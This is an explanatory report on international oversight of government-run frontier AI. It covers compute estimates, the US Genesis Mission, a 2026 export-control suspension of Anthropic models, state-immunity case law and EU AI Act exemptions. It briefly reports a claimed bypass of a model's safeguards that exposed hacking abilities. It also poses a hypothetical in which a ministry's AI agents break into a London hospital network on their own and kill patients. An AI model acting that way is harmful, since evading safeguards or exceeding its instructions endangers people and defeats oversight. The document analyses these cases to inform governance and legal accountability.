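# Bringing government-operated frontier AI projects under international safety oversight

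## What counts as a government-operated frontier AI project

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the best-known ones, and most AI safety rules are written for companies. A frontier AI project is government-operated if a state body decides what to train, holds the finished model or controls its release, regardless of who employs the engineers. Bringing such a project under international safety oversight means giving somebody outside that state, such as a treaty organisation or another government, a way to learn what the project is doing and to act if it is dangerous.

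As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any government trains and runs its own frontier model. But governments do run companies' frontier models on classified computers, adapt them for state purposes, restrict who may use them, and steer the firms that make them. Some of these arrangements already let a state turn inspectors away.

### Training, weights and inference

A developer trains a model by having computers process enormous amounts of text, code and other data and adjust billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the model performs well. Those numbers, called the model weights, are the model itself, and anyone who has the file containing them can copy it. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a computer runs a question through the weights to produce an answer. Tuning is a shorter, later round of training that adapts existing weights to a particular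 field. If a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is "open-weight", and the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. An outsider can estimate it from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. If each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second and a training run achieves 40% of that peak (its utilisation), a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would perform 2,560 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or roughly 8.8 × 10^24 operations. That is a little under the 10^25 at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and far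 below the largest company runs. A run a hundred times bigger would take 256,000 such chips for the same 100 days, or Venado alone for 27 years. A government that wants a frontier model therefore has to assemble a very large computing site or get the weights from a company that has one.

### Who holds the weights and who can refuse an inspector

The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the term "nationalisation", often used in discussions of state control of AI, obscures the practical questions: who has custody of a model, who may release it, who controls access, and who makes the final decisions. State control covers a range, with formal seizure of a company at the far end, and the table sets out five points along it. "Inspector" here means someone sent from outside the country, since a state can usually force its way into a company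 on its own soil.

| Role of the state | Who holds the weights | Who can refuse an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Customer: pays to use a company's model | The company, and the state too if it runs its own copy | The company at its own sites, the state at any site where its copy runs |
| Gatekeeper: decides whether, or to whom, a company may release a model | The company | The company, and the state, which can forbid the company to give foreigners access |
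| Shareholder: owns part of the company | The company | The company's management, subject to the state's votes |
| Director of a contractor: sets the goals and pays a private body to do the work | Usually the state, on machines that the contractor runs | The state; the contractor needs its permission to admit anyone |
| Owner and operator: employs the staff and runs the machines | The state | The state |

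In practice, governments mix these roles, and the United States currently holds at least three of them. Its role as shareholder is the least developed. In June 2026, President Donald Trump showed interest in public stakes in leading AI companies, and The Cairo Review cites the government's existing stake in the chip maker Intel as a precedent.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as an effort led by the US Department of Energy to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs it. By October 2026 the first year's cohort had reached 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Contractors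 run nearly all of the department's 17 national laboratories, so Genesis is mostly a case of a state directing contractors. Whether a contractor shares the state's immunity from foreign courts is a separate legal question.

The Department of Energy builds on what companies have done rather than trying to repeat it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) described this division of labour in slides on the Genesis Mission as "DOE starts where industry stops". The department's April 2026 factsheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, describes software agents that the laboratories build on top of the best reasoning models from US industry. It also lists, among the products, frontier reasoning models that the department and its nuclear weapons agency have tuned for their own use. Those tuned models are the closest thing on the public record to a government-operated frontier project, with a company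 doing the expensive initial training and a state body then deciding what further training the model should get.

The weapons agency is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and its part of the work is largely secret. Venado moved to a classified network in 2025, and that August NNSA (2025) announced that it was running OpenAI's latest reasoning models for research on subjects such as the ageing of plutonium. Running a model on a closed network normally requires a copy of its weights inside that network. If Venado has such a copy, a foreign inspector would need the US government's consent to examine it, and OpenAI's consent would not be enough. Running a purchased copy counts as use rather than development, so Venado in August 2025 falls outside the definition of a government-operated project. Tuning the copy for weapons work would bring Venado within the definition, but an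 outsider would find it very hard to tell whether the model was being tuned or only run.

NNSA plans to do more than buy AI. One week after the Genesis order, NNSA (2025) asked companies and universities for ideas on how to develop and deploy AI in classified settings, prepare training data and improve models. It said it wanted partners to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering", and it listed faster nuclear weapons development among the aims. The request is evidence only of NNSA's intentions, but it describes classified AI development that a state body would direct.

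Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that campaigns on nuclear weapons work at Livermore, objects that AI-assisted work there may come to rely on classified data, proprietary software and contractors' systems that ordinary public review does not cover. It says nuclear weapons activities make up about 89% of the laboratory's 2027 budget request. The group opposes the programme, and its worries about accidents are mostly conjecture. Its point about access is harder to dismiss, because a reviewer without clearance cannot repeat a safety assessment that depends on secret records.

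Genesis also includes the department's open models programme, launched on 7 August 2026 according to Sina's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. The programme's first model, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project with Arcee AI, an American company whose largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* says that the release will include the weights and a technical report, and that people will approve decisions on safety, security, publication and use of resources. The model is meant to do scientific work such as modernising old code and running simulations, a narrower aim than matching frontier models in general ability.

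Once a state publishes a model's weights, it can no longer stop outsiders from testing that model, because anyone with enough hardware can do so without asking. It can still refuse inspection of versions adapted in private. One reason Argonne gives for open weights is that laboratories can adapt a model to a specialised field inside their own infrastructure. A test of the public version would reveal little about a version that a weapons laboratory had tuned afterwards.

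### The June 2026 restriction and the Super Intelligence Force

The US government acted as gatekeeper on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order under which companies may voluntarily offer new frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says the order includes classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, notes that the order disclaims any authority to create licensing requirements for AI models.

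Ten days later the government imposed a licence requirement through export controls instead. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the danger justified the directive to suspend access. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the evidence as verbal and the technique as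 narrow. It says the technique amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not settle the dispute.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick's conditions required Anthropic to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls. In the same period, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

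The legal basis was weak. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out that when a foreigner queries a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so it is unsettled whether export law applies. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, but the models had already gone offline the day the letter arrived, and they stayed offline for 18 days.

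For those 18 days a state body controlled the release of two frontier models, which meets one part of the definition of a government-operated project, although Anthropic had chosen what to train and still held the weights. A state with this kind of control can also shut out foreign inspectors whom the company is willing to admit. Anthropic says that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the June directive covered foreign governments as well as foreign companies. British testers would therefore have needed an American licence to continue.

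In October Trump added a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI), which trains no models. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Clayton as its leader, alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risks and did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders warned companies against late reporting, but public accounts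 describe no equivalent channel for incidents in the government's own laboratories.

### China's steering of private labs

China's leading AI developers are mostly private or partly private firms, and The Cairo Review's essay argues that Beijing has little need to seize them. Beijing can already shape what they do through party channels, cybersecurity reviews, compulsory model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and partnerships with state-owned enterprises, which the essay calls "state steering". The essay also argues that a nationalised lab could lose its best people and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computers, because frontier work depends on scarce engineers, open research networks and commercial customers.

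This puts the Chinese state somewhere between gatekeeper and director on the range of roles. The firms hold the weights, but it is hard to imagine one of them admitting a foreign inspector against Beijing's wishes. The essay also finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. That lack of evidence counts for less because China's system is so closed. The essay's account of how steering works in practice is also more an analyst's reading of policy documents than a record of specific orders to firms.

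### Will governments take over?

The nationalisation debate is about how far and how fast states will move towards ownership. The Cairo Review expects the United States to go by stages. The government would first use reporting and model evaluations to see what the labs are doing. It would then attach conditions to the release of models, and later draw the labs into classified development and give them priority for chips and power. It would seize the labs outright only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. The process could speed up if a model crossed a recognised danger threshold, officials learned of a major training run too late, the military came to depend on the models, or there was a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

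AI companies have helped make the case for government control. Anthropic at first withheld Mythos from the general public because of what it could do to computer security, which the essay treats as a concession that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law, and would risk driving away the people who make a lab valuable. Rasser proposes a middle course, a statutory review agency with defined emergency powers and a path to mutual recognition with allied countries. This would make the treatment of companies more predictable, but would not by itself give anyone access to a weapons laboratory.

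Events have not followed the stages in order. NNSA was seeking partners for classified AI development in December 2025, six months before the June order set up a 30-day window for the government to examine companies' models ahead of release. A state can start developing AI in secret while it is still working out how to regulate companies, so the lack of any known state-run frontier model is less reassuring than it sounds. The Energy Department says openly that it builds on industry's models, which also suggests that no such model exists, but this evidence comes from public documents, where a secret project would not appear.

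### Why a state is harder to oversee than a company

Oversight consists of four jobs. Declaring means formally reporting which computing sites, training runs and models exist. Inspecting means checking that report and looking for anything it omits. Judging safety means testing a model and deciding whether its risks are acceptable, which can't be done by counting chips. Responding to breaches covers what others do when a developer hides something, refuses entry or runs a model it should have stopped.

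The United States has at least rough versions of all four for companies. A 2023 executive order under President Joe Biden required developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters. Federal evaluators test new models, mostly by agreement, and the June letter was a response, whatever its merits. To the extent that these measures worked, they did so because the government had authority over the companies.

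No one has that kind of authority over a state. A state makes the law on its territory, so it can exempt its own laboratories from rules it imposes on firms. It also classifies the evidence. Anthropic complained that the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. A foreign body asking about a model on a classified network could expect no more than that, and would have no domestic court where it could press for more. The state also commands the police. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but obeyed it the same day, because a company that defies an export order faces prosecution. If guards at Los Alamos turn away an international inspector, nobody can force them to let the inspector in, since they work for the government that is refusing entry.

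## What state immunity protects and what it leaves open

Someone harmed by a government's AI model could try suing that government in another country. State immunity would usually defeat the case, because it bars one state's courts, with some exceptions, from trying another state or seizing its property. The rule is justified on the grounds that states are legal equals, so none has authority over another. It comes from customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice and regard as binding. Each country applies it through its own statutes and court decisions, so the exceptions differ. Britain has the State Immunity Act 1978, the United States has the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 (FSIA), and China passed its first general statute on the subject in 2023.

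### Immunity from trial and immunity from seizure

A claimant suing a foreign state in a British court has to overcome two immunities. The first is immunity from trial. The court must dismiss the case unless an exception in the State Immunity Act 1978 applies, and it must check this even if the state doesn't appear. A claimant who wins then faces the stronger immunity of state property. The court can't order seizure unless the property is in commercial use or the state has agreed in writing, and agreeing to a trial doesn't count as agreeing to seizure.

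Most countries grant immunity from trial only for sovereign acts, which only a state can perform, and withhold it for commercial acts, which any private party could perform. The nearest thing to a worldwide code is the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property* (2004). These are the articles that matter most for a government-operated AI project:

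| Article | Rule | Effect on a state AI project |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A state is immune from other states' courts unless another article removes the immunity | A lawsuit fails unless the claimant finds an exception |
| 7 | A state can consent to a court's jurisdiction by treaty, in a written contract or in the case itself | An AI safety treaty could contain the consent |
| 10 | No immunity in disputes over commercial transactions with foreign people or companies | Covers selling access to a model, but not to another government |
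| 12 | No immunity for injury or damage to tangible property if the act took place at least partly in the country and its author was there | Leaves out operators who work from abroad |
| 18 and 19 | No seizure before judgment without consent or earmarked property; afterwards, also property in non-governmental use | Most of the project's equipment is safe from creditors |
| 21 | Military, diplomatic and central bank property does not count as commercial | Protects a defence ministry's computers |
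| 24 | No fine for refusing a court's order to produce documents | The state can keep its training records and logs |

The Convention has not entered into force. It needs 30 parties, and the United Nations listed 25 in August 2025. The Dutch government's Treaty Database showed the same 25 a year later. China, India, Russia and the United Kingdom have signed without ratifying, and the United States has not signed. Five of the parties (Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden) have declared that they read the Convention as not applying to military activities. At least in those countries' view, customary international law would therefore still govern a model run by armed forces even if the Convention entered into force.

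### Is training a model a commercial act?

Private companies train frontier models, so training looks like something any private party could do. Whether a court would therefore treat a government's training as commercial depends on how it distinguishes commercial from sovereign activity. Under the FSIA, American judges must look at the nature of an activity and ignore its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the US Supreme Court gave the example of a government buying boots for its army, which is commercial because companies buy boots too.

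English judges look at the whole context. In *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026), a UK Supreme Court case about spyware, Lord Leggatt reviewed earlier decisions that show how much the approach matters. An Austrian court ruled in 1961 that driving a car with mail for the US embassy was a private act, since anyone can drive a car. In the 1990s the English Court of Appeal considered allegedly negligent treatment at a US military hospital in Britain. Private hospitals also treat patients, but the court classed this treatment as sovereign because of where it took place and whom it was for. The UN Convention is a compromise in which the nature of an act comes first, but its purpose can count if the parties agree or the local courts usually consider it.

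No court appears to have applied these tests to training a model. If a defence ministry trains one for military use, the military hospital case suggests that an English court would treat the training as a sovereign act. In the United States, a claimant could argue that the training is commercial because OpenAI and Anthropic do the same thing for profit, which is a respectable argument under the nature test. The ministry's contract to buy the chips would be commercial in either country.

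Training a model for scientific research is harder to classify. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, wrote in 1986 of a "grey zone" around the core of clearly sovereign acts, and such training probably falls in that zone. Universities and companies do research without any special powers of government, so a science ministry that trained an open model with a private partner, as the US Department of Energy is doing with Genesis-Science-1, would have a fairly weak claim to immunity. The claim would be stronger if a weapons laboratory later tuned the same weights for classified work.

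Selling access to a model clearly falls under the commercial exception, because both the British Act and the Convention define a contract to supply services as commercial. This mainly helps customers, since courts look at the act on which a claim rests, and a third party whose computers the model damaged would not be suing over the sale. Governments that buy access from each other can't use the exception.

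### Why immunity does not cancel a state's duties

The leading authority on what state immunity does is *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), usually called Germany v. Italy, a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. During the Second World War, German forces deported Italians to Germany for forced labour. Italian courts let victims sue Germany for compensation, and Germany took Italy to the ICJ. The Court ruled that Germany was immune from these suits, but it did not doubt that the conduct was gravely unlawful, and immunity did not change that. As the International Crimes Database's *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* summarises the reasoning, rules about whether conduct is lawful and rules about which court may hear a case deal with different questions, so one can't override the other.

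The ruling also shows that state property is protected separately. Claimants had registered a charge against Villa Vigoni, a German cultural centre on Lake Como. The ICJ found that this was a further breach because Germany used the building for a governmental, non-commercial purpose.

Individual officials have their own immunities. In *Arrest Warrant of 11 April 2000* (2002), the International Court of Justice ruled by thirteen votes to three that Belgium had wronged the Democratic Republic of the Congo by issuing a warrant for the Congo's serving foreign minister, because a foreign minister has full immunity from foreign criminal courts while in office. The judges added that the minister's own country could still prosecute or waive the immunity, and that an international criminal court with jurisdiction could hold a trial. Foreign courts could also try a former minister for some acts. The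 same reasoning would protect a serving head of government who approved a reckless training run. The engineers and laboratory directors would have a narrower immunity, covering only what they did in an official capacity.

In both cases immunity did not stop the ICJ from judging a state. In a 1957 European treaty, Italy and Germany had accepted its jurisdiction over their disputes. Immunity protects a state from the courts of other states, but not from a body whose authority it has accepted. States can also give up immunity in national courts by treaty. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court confirms waiver of state immunity in enforcement of ICSID awards*, the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that states which join the ICSID Convention, a treaty on investment disputes, give up their immunity when an investor asks an English court to recognise an award. Nuclear inspectors likewise enter sites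 because governments have agreed to it. State immunity is therefore no legal obstacle to an international AI inspectorate, but the inspectorate would have only the powers that states gave it.

A state also remains responsible for harm under international law. The International Law Commission set out the general rules in its 2001 articles, which courts widely treat as customary law. A state owes reparation if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The acts of a ministry or an army always count as the state's own, and so do those of a private body acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

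The articles don't mention AI. The better view is that a model's actions are attributable to the ministry that chose to run it, even if no official chose those particular actions. No tribunal has tested this. Showing a breach is likely to be harder than showing attribution, especially after an accident. The rule against intervening in another state's affairs requires coercion, which hardly describes a model that got out of control. Claimants would have to rely on a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities under its control don't harm other states. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines that it must have known were in its waters. Nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a frontier model, which is one practical reason to write testing standards into a treaty.

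### Bahrain v Shehabi

*Shehabi* is the most important recent ruling for AI because it concerns harm done through a computer by people in another country. Saeed Shehabi, a journalist and leading Bahraini dissident, has lived in Britain since 1973. Moosa Mohammed, a photographer and activist, arrived in 2006. They allege that from about September 2011 agents of Bahrain infected their computers with FinSpy, a program that can copy files, intercept messages and switch on the microphone and camera. The operators probably worked outside Britain, through a server in Bahrain. The two men learned of the surveillance around August 2014, and both say the discovery caused them psychiatric injury. Bahrain denies the allegations. The judges assumed they were true in order to decide whether a trial could go ahead.

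Section 5 of the State Immunity Act removes immunity for death, personal injury and damage to tangible property caused by "an act or omission in the United Kingdom". It makes no exception for sovereign acts such as spying, so the case depended on where the hacking took place.

On 27 July 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled against Bahrain by three judges to two. The majority, Lord Lloyd-Jones, Lord Hamblen and Lady Simler, started from the wording of section 5, which requires "an act" in Britain that helped to cause the injury. It doesn't require every act to have happened there, or the person responsible to have been there. An act can be done remotely or by automated means. Installing and running the spyware and activating the cameras all happened on computers in Britain, so those were acts in Britain. The European Convention on State Immunity, a 1972 treaty that the Act enabled Britain to join,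 does require the person who caused the injury to have been present. The majority concluded that Parliament had deliberately left this condition out.

The majority also argued that the opposite reading would produce arbitrary results. Under that reading, a state whose agents planted a bomb in London could face a trial, while one that used a drone flown from abroad would be immune. Similarly, if foreign operatives disabled National Health Service computers and patients died, the majority thought the state should not have immunity merely because the operatives had acted from abroad.

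Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought that this confused acts with their effects. If someone on the Scottish bank of the River Tweed shoots a person on the English bank, the shooting happens in Scotland, even though the injury happens in England. On the same reasoning, an operator typing commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain. His objection from customary law is more serious. In his view, custom now permits a state to deny immunity for sovereign acts that cause injury on its territory, but only if the foreign agent was there at the time. He found no court in any country that had gone further, and concluded that the ruling puts Britain in breach of international law. Lord Burrows agreed with the essentials of his dissent.

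The majority accepted that they had seen no case in which a court tried a state for the acts of an absent agent. They replied that the presence condition came from a treaty on enforcing foreign judgments and had little to do with immunity. They did not decide what customary international law now requires, holding only that Parliament had a reasonable basis for its choice in 1978. This is a weak answer to Lord Leggatt's argument about custom, and a foreign government could use the dissent to argue that a British trial itself violates international law, as Germany argued about the Italian trials. British courts must still follow the majority. The majority's reading also suits AI better, since a model's operator has little reason to travel to the place where the model acts.

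Other countries may not follow. Russia's 2015 immunity law requires whoever caused the harm to have been on Russian territory. China's law refers to acts "in PRC territory", which could be read to include or exclude harm done from abroad, though Lord Leggatt saw no reason to think it covers such harm.

### The American rule, and contractors

American courts reached the opposite result on almost the same facts. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American citizen living in Maryland, using the pseudonym Kidane, alleged that Ethiopia had sent an email that infected a home computer with FinSpy. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the claim because Ethiopia's agents had planned and launched the operation abroad. The FSIA also has an exception for injury in the United States, but American courts apply it only if the "entire tort" happened there, meaning the wrongful act as well as the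 injury. As the UK Supreme Court explained, part of the difference comes from the statutes' wording, since the American one refers to "the" wrongful act of the foreign state and the British one to "an" act. Congress added an exception in 2016 for physical injury from international terrorism in the United States, but it does not cover negligence, so it would not help the victims of an accident.

Suing the contractor may work better. In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company, in California for using WhatsApp's servers to deliver Pegasus spyware to about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that it shared its government customers' immunity. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2021 because the FSIA gives immunity to foreign states and their agencies, and NSO was neither. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. The trial judge later penalised NSO for failing to hand over evidence, including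 source code, and a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in 2025. The judge cut the award to roughly $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

In an American court, a private Chinese AI company that merely follows Beijing's guidance would probably have no immunity. A company in which the Chinese state directly owns most of the shares would count as an agency of the state and be immune unless one of the usual exceptions applied. Under British law, immunity depends more on what the company did. A body separate from the government is immune only if the claim concerns something it did in the exercise of sovereign authority and the state itself would have been immune. The private contractor that runs Los Alamos might meet the first condition for weapons work, but would have much more difficulty meeting it for a joint project with a company. Closer state direction strengthens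 a contractor's case for sharing the state's immunity, but also makes it clearer that the state is responsible for the contractor's conduct under international law.

### A hospital network in London

Suppose a foreign ministry runs a frontier model on computers in its own capital. Software agents based on the model enter the network of a London hospital group and disable equipment. Several patients die, and some scanners are damaged beyond repair.

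The families can claim for the deaths and the hospital group for the scanners. Wiped records or lost income would probably not be enough on their own, because section 5 covers only bodily or psychiatric injury and damage to tangible property. Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk write in *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States* (2026) that a spyware claim based only on economic loss or exposed private information likewise falls outside the exception. Financial losses that follow from a qualifying injury may be recoverable.

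The claimants have to serve their claim through the Foreign Office, which sends it to the other state's foreign ministry. The state's time for responding starts two months after the claim arrives there. If the state claims immunity, *Shehabi* favours the claimants, because this hospital example closely resembles the majority's own. They still have to show that the act in Britain was the state's. The majority had in mind human operators using computers as tools. If the ministry had told its AI agents to do something harmless and they entered the hospital's network on their own, its lawyers would argue that the state did nothing in London. The reference to automated means suggests that this argument would fail, but the court did not decide the point. If armed forces caused the damage during an armed conflict, the ministry could also cite *Germany v. Italy*, where the ICJ upheld immunity for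 such acts.

Getting past immunity can take years: Shehabi and Mohammed sued in 2020 and needed six years to win on that issue alone. The claimants in the hospital case would then have to prove who ran the model and that it caused the deaths. A foreign government ministry holds the best evidence, the model's logs, and the 1978 Act forbids the court to fine a state for refusing to disclose them. Without the logs, investigators would have to work from traces left on the hospital's machines.

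An individual can win a case against a foreign state over hacking. Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi dissident in London, used expert analysis to prove that Pegasus had infected two phones, and in 2026 he won a judgment against Saudi Arabia. According to Anstis and colleagues, the High Court awarded him about £100,000 for psychiatric injury and more than £2.5 million for lost earnings. But Saudi Arabia had stopped taking part after the court denied it immunity, so his evidence never faced a serious defence.

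If the state doesn't appear and the hospital's claimants win by default, the state's time for asking the court to set the judgment aside starts to run only two months after its foreign ministry receives a copy. The state's immunity is stronger when the claimants try to collect. They can't seize the embassy, its ordinary bank account, the central bank's reserves or military equipment. They need property in Britain that the state uses for commerce, such as an office block that it lets to tenants. The ambassador can certify that an asset is not commercial, and the court must accept this unless the claimants prove otherwise. In WLR Daily's *SerVaas Inc v Rafidain Bank* (2012), a law report on a company's attempt to collect from Iraq, the test is how the state has used the property, whatever its origin. A state with no commercial assets in Britain may never pay. The court also can't order the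 ministry to switch off the model, because the Act rules out injunctions against a state that hasn't agreed to them in writing.

The London claimants' case would fail in an American court because the FSIA's tort exception covers only injury in the United States. If the hospital were in Boston, the case would still fail under *Doe v. Ethiopia*, before the court considered the patients' injuries, because the ministry ran the model from abroad. The claimants could try the separate exception for commercial acts that have a direct effect in the United States, but American judges have treated state hacking as a sovereign act, so they would do better to look for a contractor to sue.

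The British government could also raise the matter directly with the other state. Immunity would not prevent this, but Britain would need a forum. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so either could decline to appear there unless some treaty already bound it. Britain would also have to explain its own position. Its attorney general said in 2018 that international law contains no separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty by cyber operations, but the *Shehabi* majority described the alleged hacking as a breach of international law. Britain could rely on the narrower rule against intervention if the attack was deliberate, but after an accident it would have only the duty of care, which is unsettled.

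### Documents and entry before any harm

Safety oversight is supposed to work before anyone is hurt, but the law gives outsiders much less power at that stage. Section 5 applies only after an injury. Immunity doesn't stop a foreign regulator from asking a ministry for its test results, but the regulator can't enforce the request.

The main obstacle to entry is territorial sovereignty. The ICJ's predecessor held in the *Lotus* case (1927) that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. British officials would therefore need American consent to enter Los Alamos even if state immunity didn't exist.

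Immunity matters more for documents. Even in a lawsuit that a British court has agreed to hear, a state that withholds records risks only that the judge will draw conclusions from the refusal. American courts have gone further. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, rising to $80,000 a week, for failing to disclose its assets to a creditor. But a creditor trying to collect such a fine would again face the immunity of state property.

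A regulator has more power at home. It can demand records from a private contractor or cloud company with offices in its country, and *WhatsApp v. NSO* shows that a contractor can't always claim immunity because its customers are governments. If the foreign state wants to sell access to its model, the regulator can require testing first, unless the law it applies exempts national security work. This gives the regulator some leverage over states that want foreign customers, but not over a defence ministry that keeps its model on a classified network and doesn't need them.

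### Data embassies

A government might also run its computers in another country. The host's ordinary laws would normally apply to the building, although the equipment inside would keep its immunity from seizure. A "data embassy" agreement removes much of the host's control. Estonia made the first one with Luxembourg in 2017, so that copies of its essential state records would survive an attack or invasion. Embassy protections do not automatically cover a server hall, because it is not a diplomatic mission. The agreement provides similar protection by barring Luxembourg's officials from entering without Estonia's permission and exempting the premises from search and seizure.

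Estonia's site stores backups and is far too small to train a frontier model. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator proposed a more ambitious arrangement in its draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let foreign governments have data centres in the kingdom that operate under their own laws. If a state trained a model at such a site on the terms Estonia obtained, the host country would have no right to inspect the work.

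The host has bargaining power before it signs. It could refuse to protect a site used for large training runs, or protect it only if the guest government reports its computing use and admits an agreed inspector. A guest government that consented to these terms could not invoke immunity to avoid them. The host could also measure the site's electricity consumption from outside the building, and the amount used for frontier training would be hard to disguise.

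## Government and military exemptions in AI laws and safety treaties

Governments left some of their own work out of the AI laws and safety treaties they wrote, so often there is no rule to apply to it. State immunity keeps a court from applying a rule to a foreign state, but an exclusion holds in every forum, including the state's own courts and any international body whose jurisdiction it has accepted. An exclusion can also cover private contractors, who often have no immunity.

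Three hypothetical models help show how wide each exclusion is. A research ministry trains the open science model for scientists and lets anyone download the weights. A weapons laboratory trains the classified model, which never leaves a secret network. A ministry publishes the weights of the dual-use model, and the armed forces run an adapted copy.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has no general exemption for governments. Most of its duties fall on "providers", which Article 3 defines to include a "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. Providers of the most powerful models must test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model weights. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

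Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes a large part of state activity from the law. The text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, has two main provisions. The first preserves member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body they entrust with the work. The second exempts AI systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of who does so. Because this exemption depends on a system's purpose rather than its owner, it covers a company that builds a system only for an army as well as the army itself.

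The EU AI Act's preamble justifies the military exemption partly on the ground that defence policy is subject to public international law, described there as "the more appropriate legal framework" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*). This is a poor justification for frontier AI because international law has no testing standards for such models, only an unsettled duty of care.

Article 2(4) is much narrower. It exempts foreign public authorities and international organisations that use AI in police and judicial cooperation with the EU, provided they adequately protect people's rights. Since the drafters wrote an exemption for that case, they presumably expected the Act to apply to foreign authorities in other cases.

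The open science model is outside the Act while the ministry is still developing it. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that the regulation does not cover research, development and prototyping before release, and the same exclusion applies to companies. After release the ministry is probably a provider, but it could still argue on two grounds that the Act does not apply. First, placing a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving it away but may not include a purely academic release. Second, the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. This second argument is weak for a general-purpose model that anyone can download and use for anything, and much stronger for one that stays inside the ministry's own laboratories.

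The EU AI Act exempts the classified model but partly covers the dual-use model. Under Recital 24, a system with both excluded and ordinary purposes must comply, though the armed forces remain free to use it. The ministry would have to meet the Act's duties for the version it published, but nobody would have to test the army's adapted copy.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, but the limit is unclear in practice. An article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, points out that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, meaning ordinary policing, which the Act does cover. It also argues that the exemption is in tension with EU case law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applies when a government orders telecoms companies to keep customers' data for national security reasons. A similar ruling on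 AI could bring some companies that work for security services back under the Act. It would do little about a model that a state trains and runs itself, because the same judgment left measures that states carry out directly to national law.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

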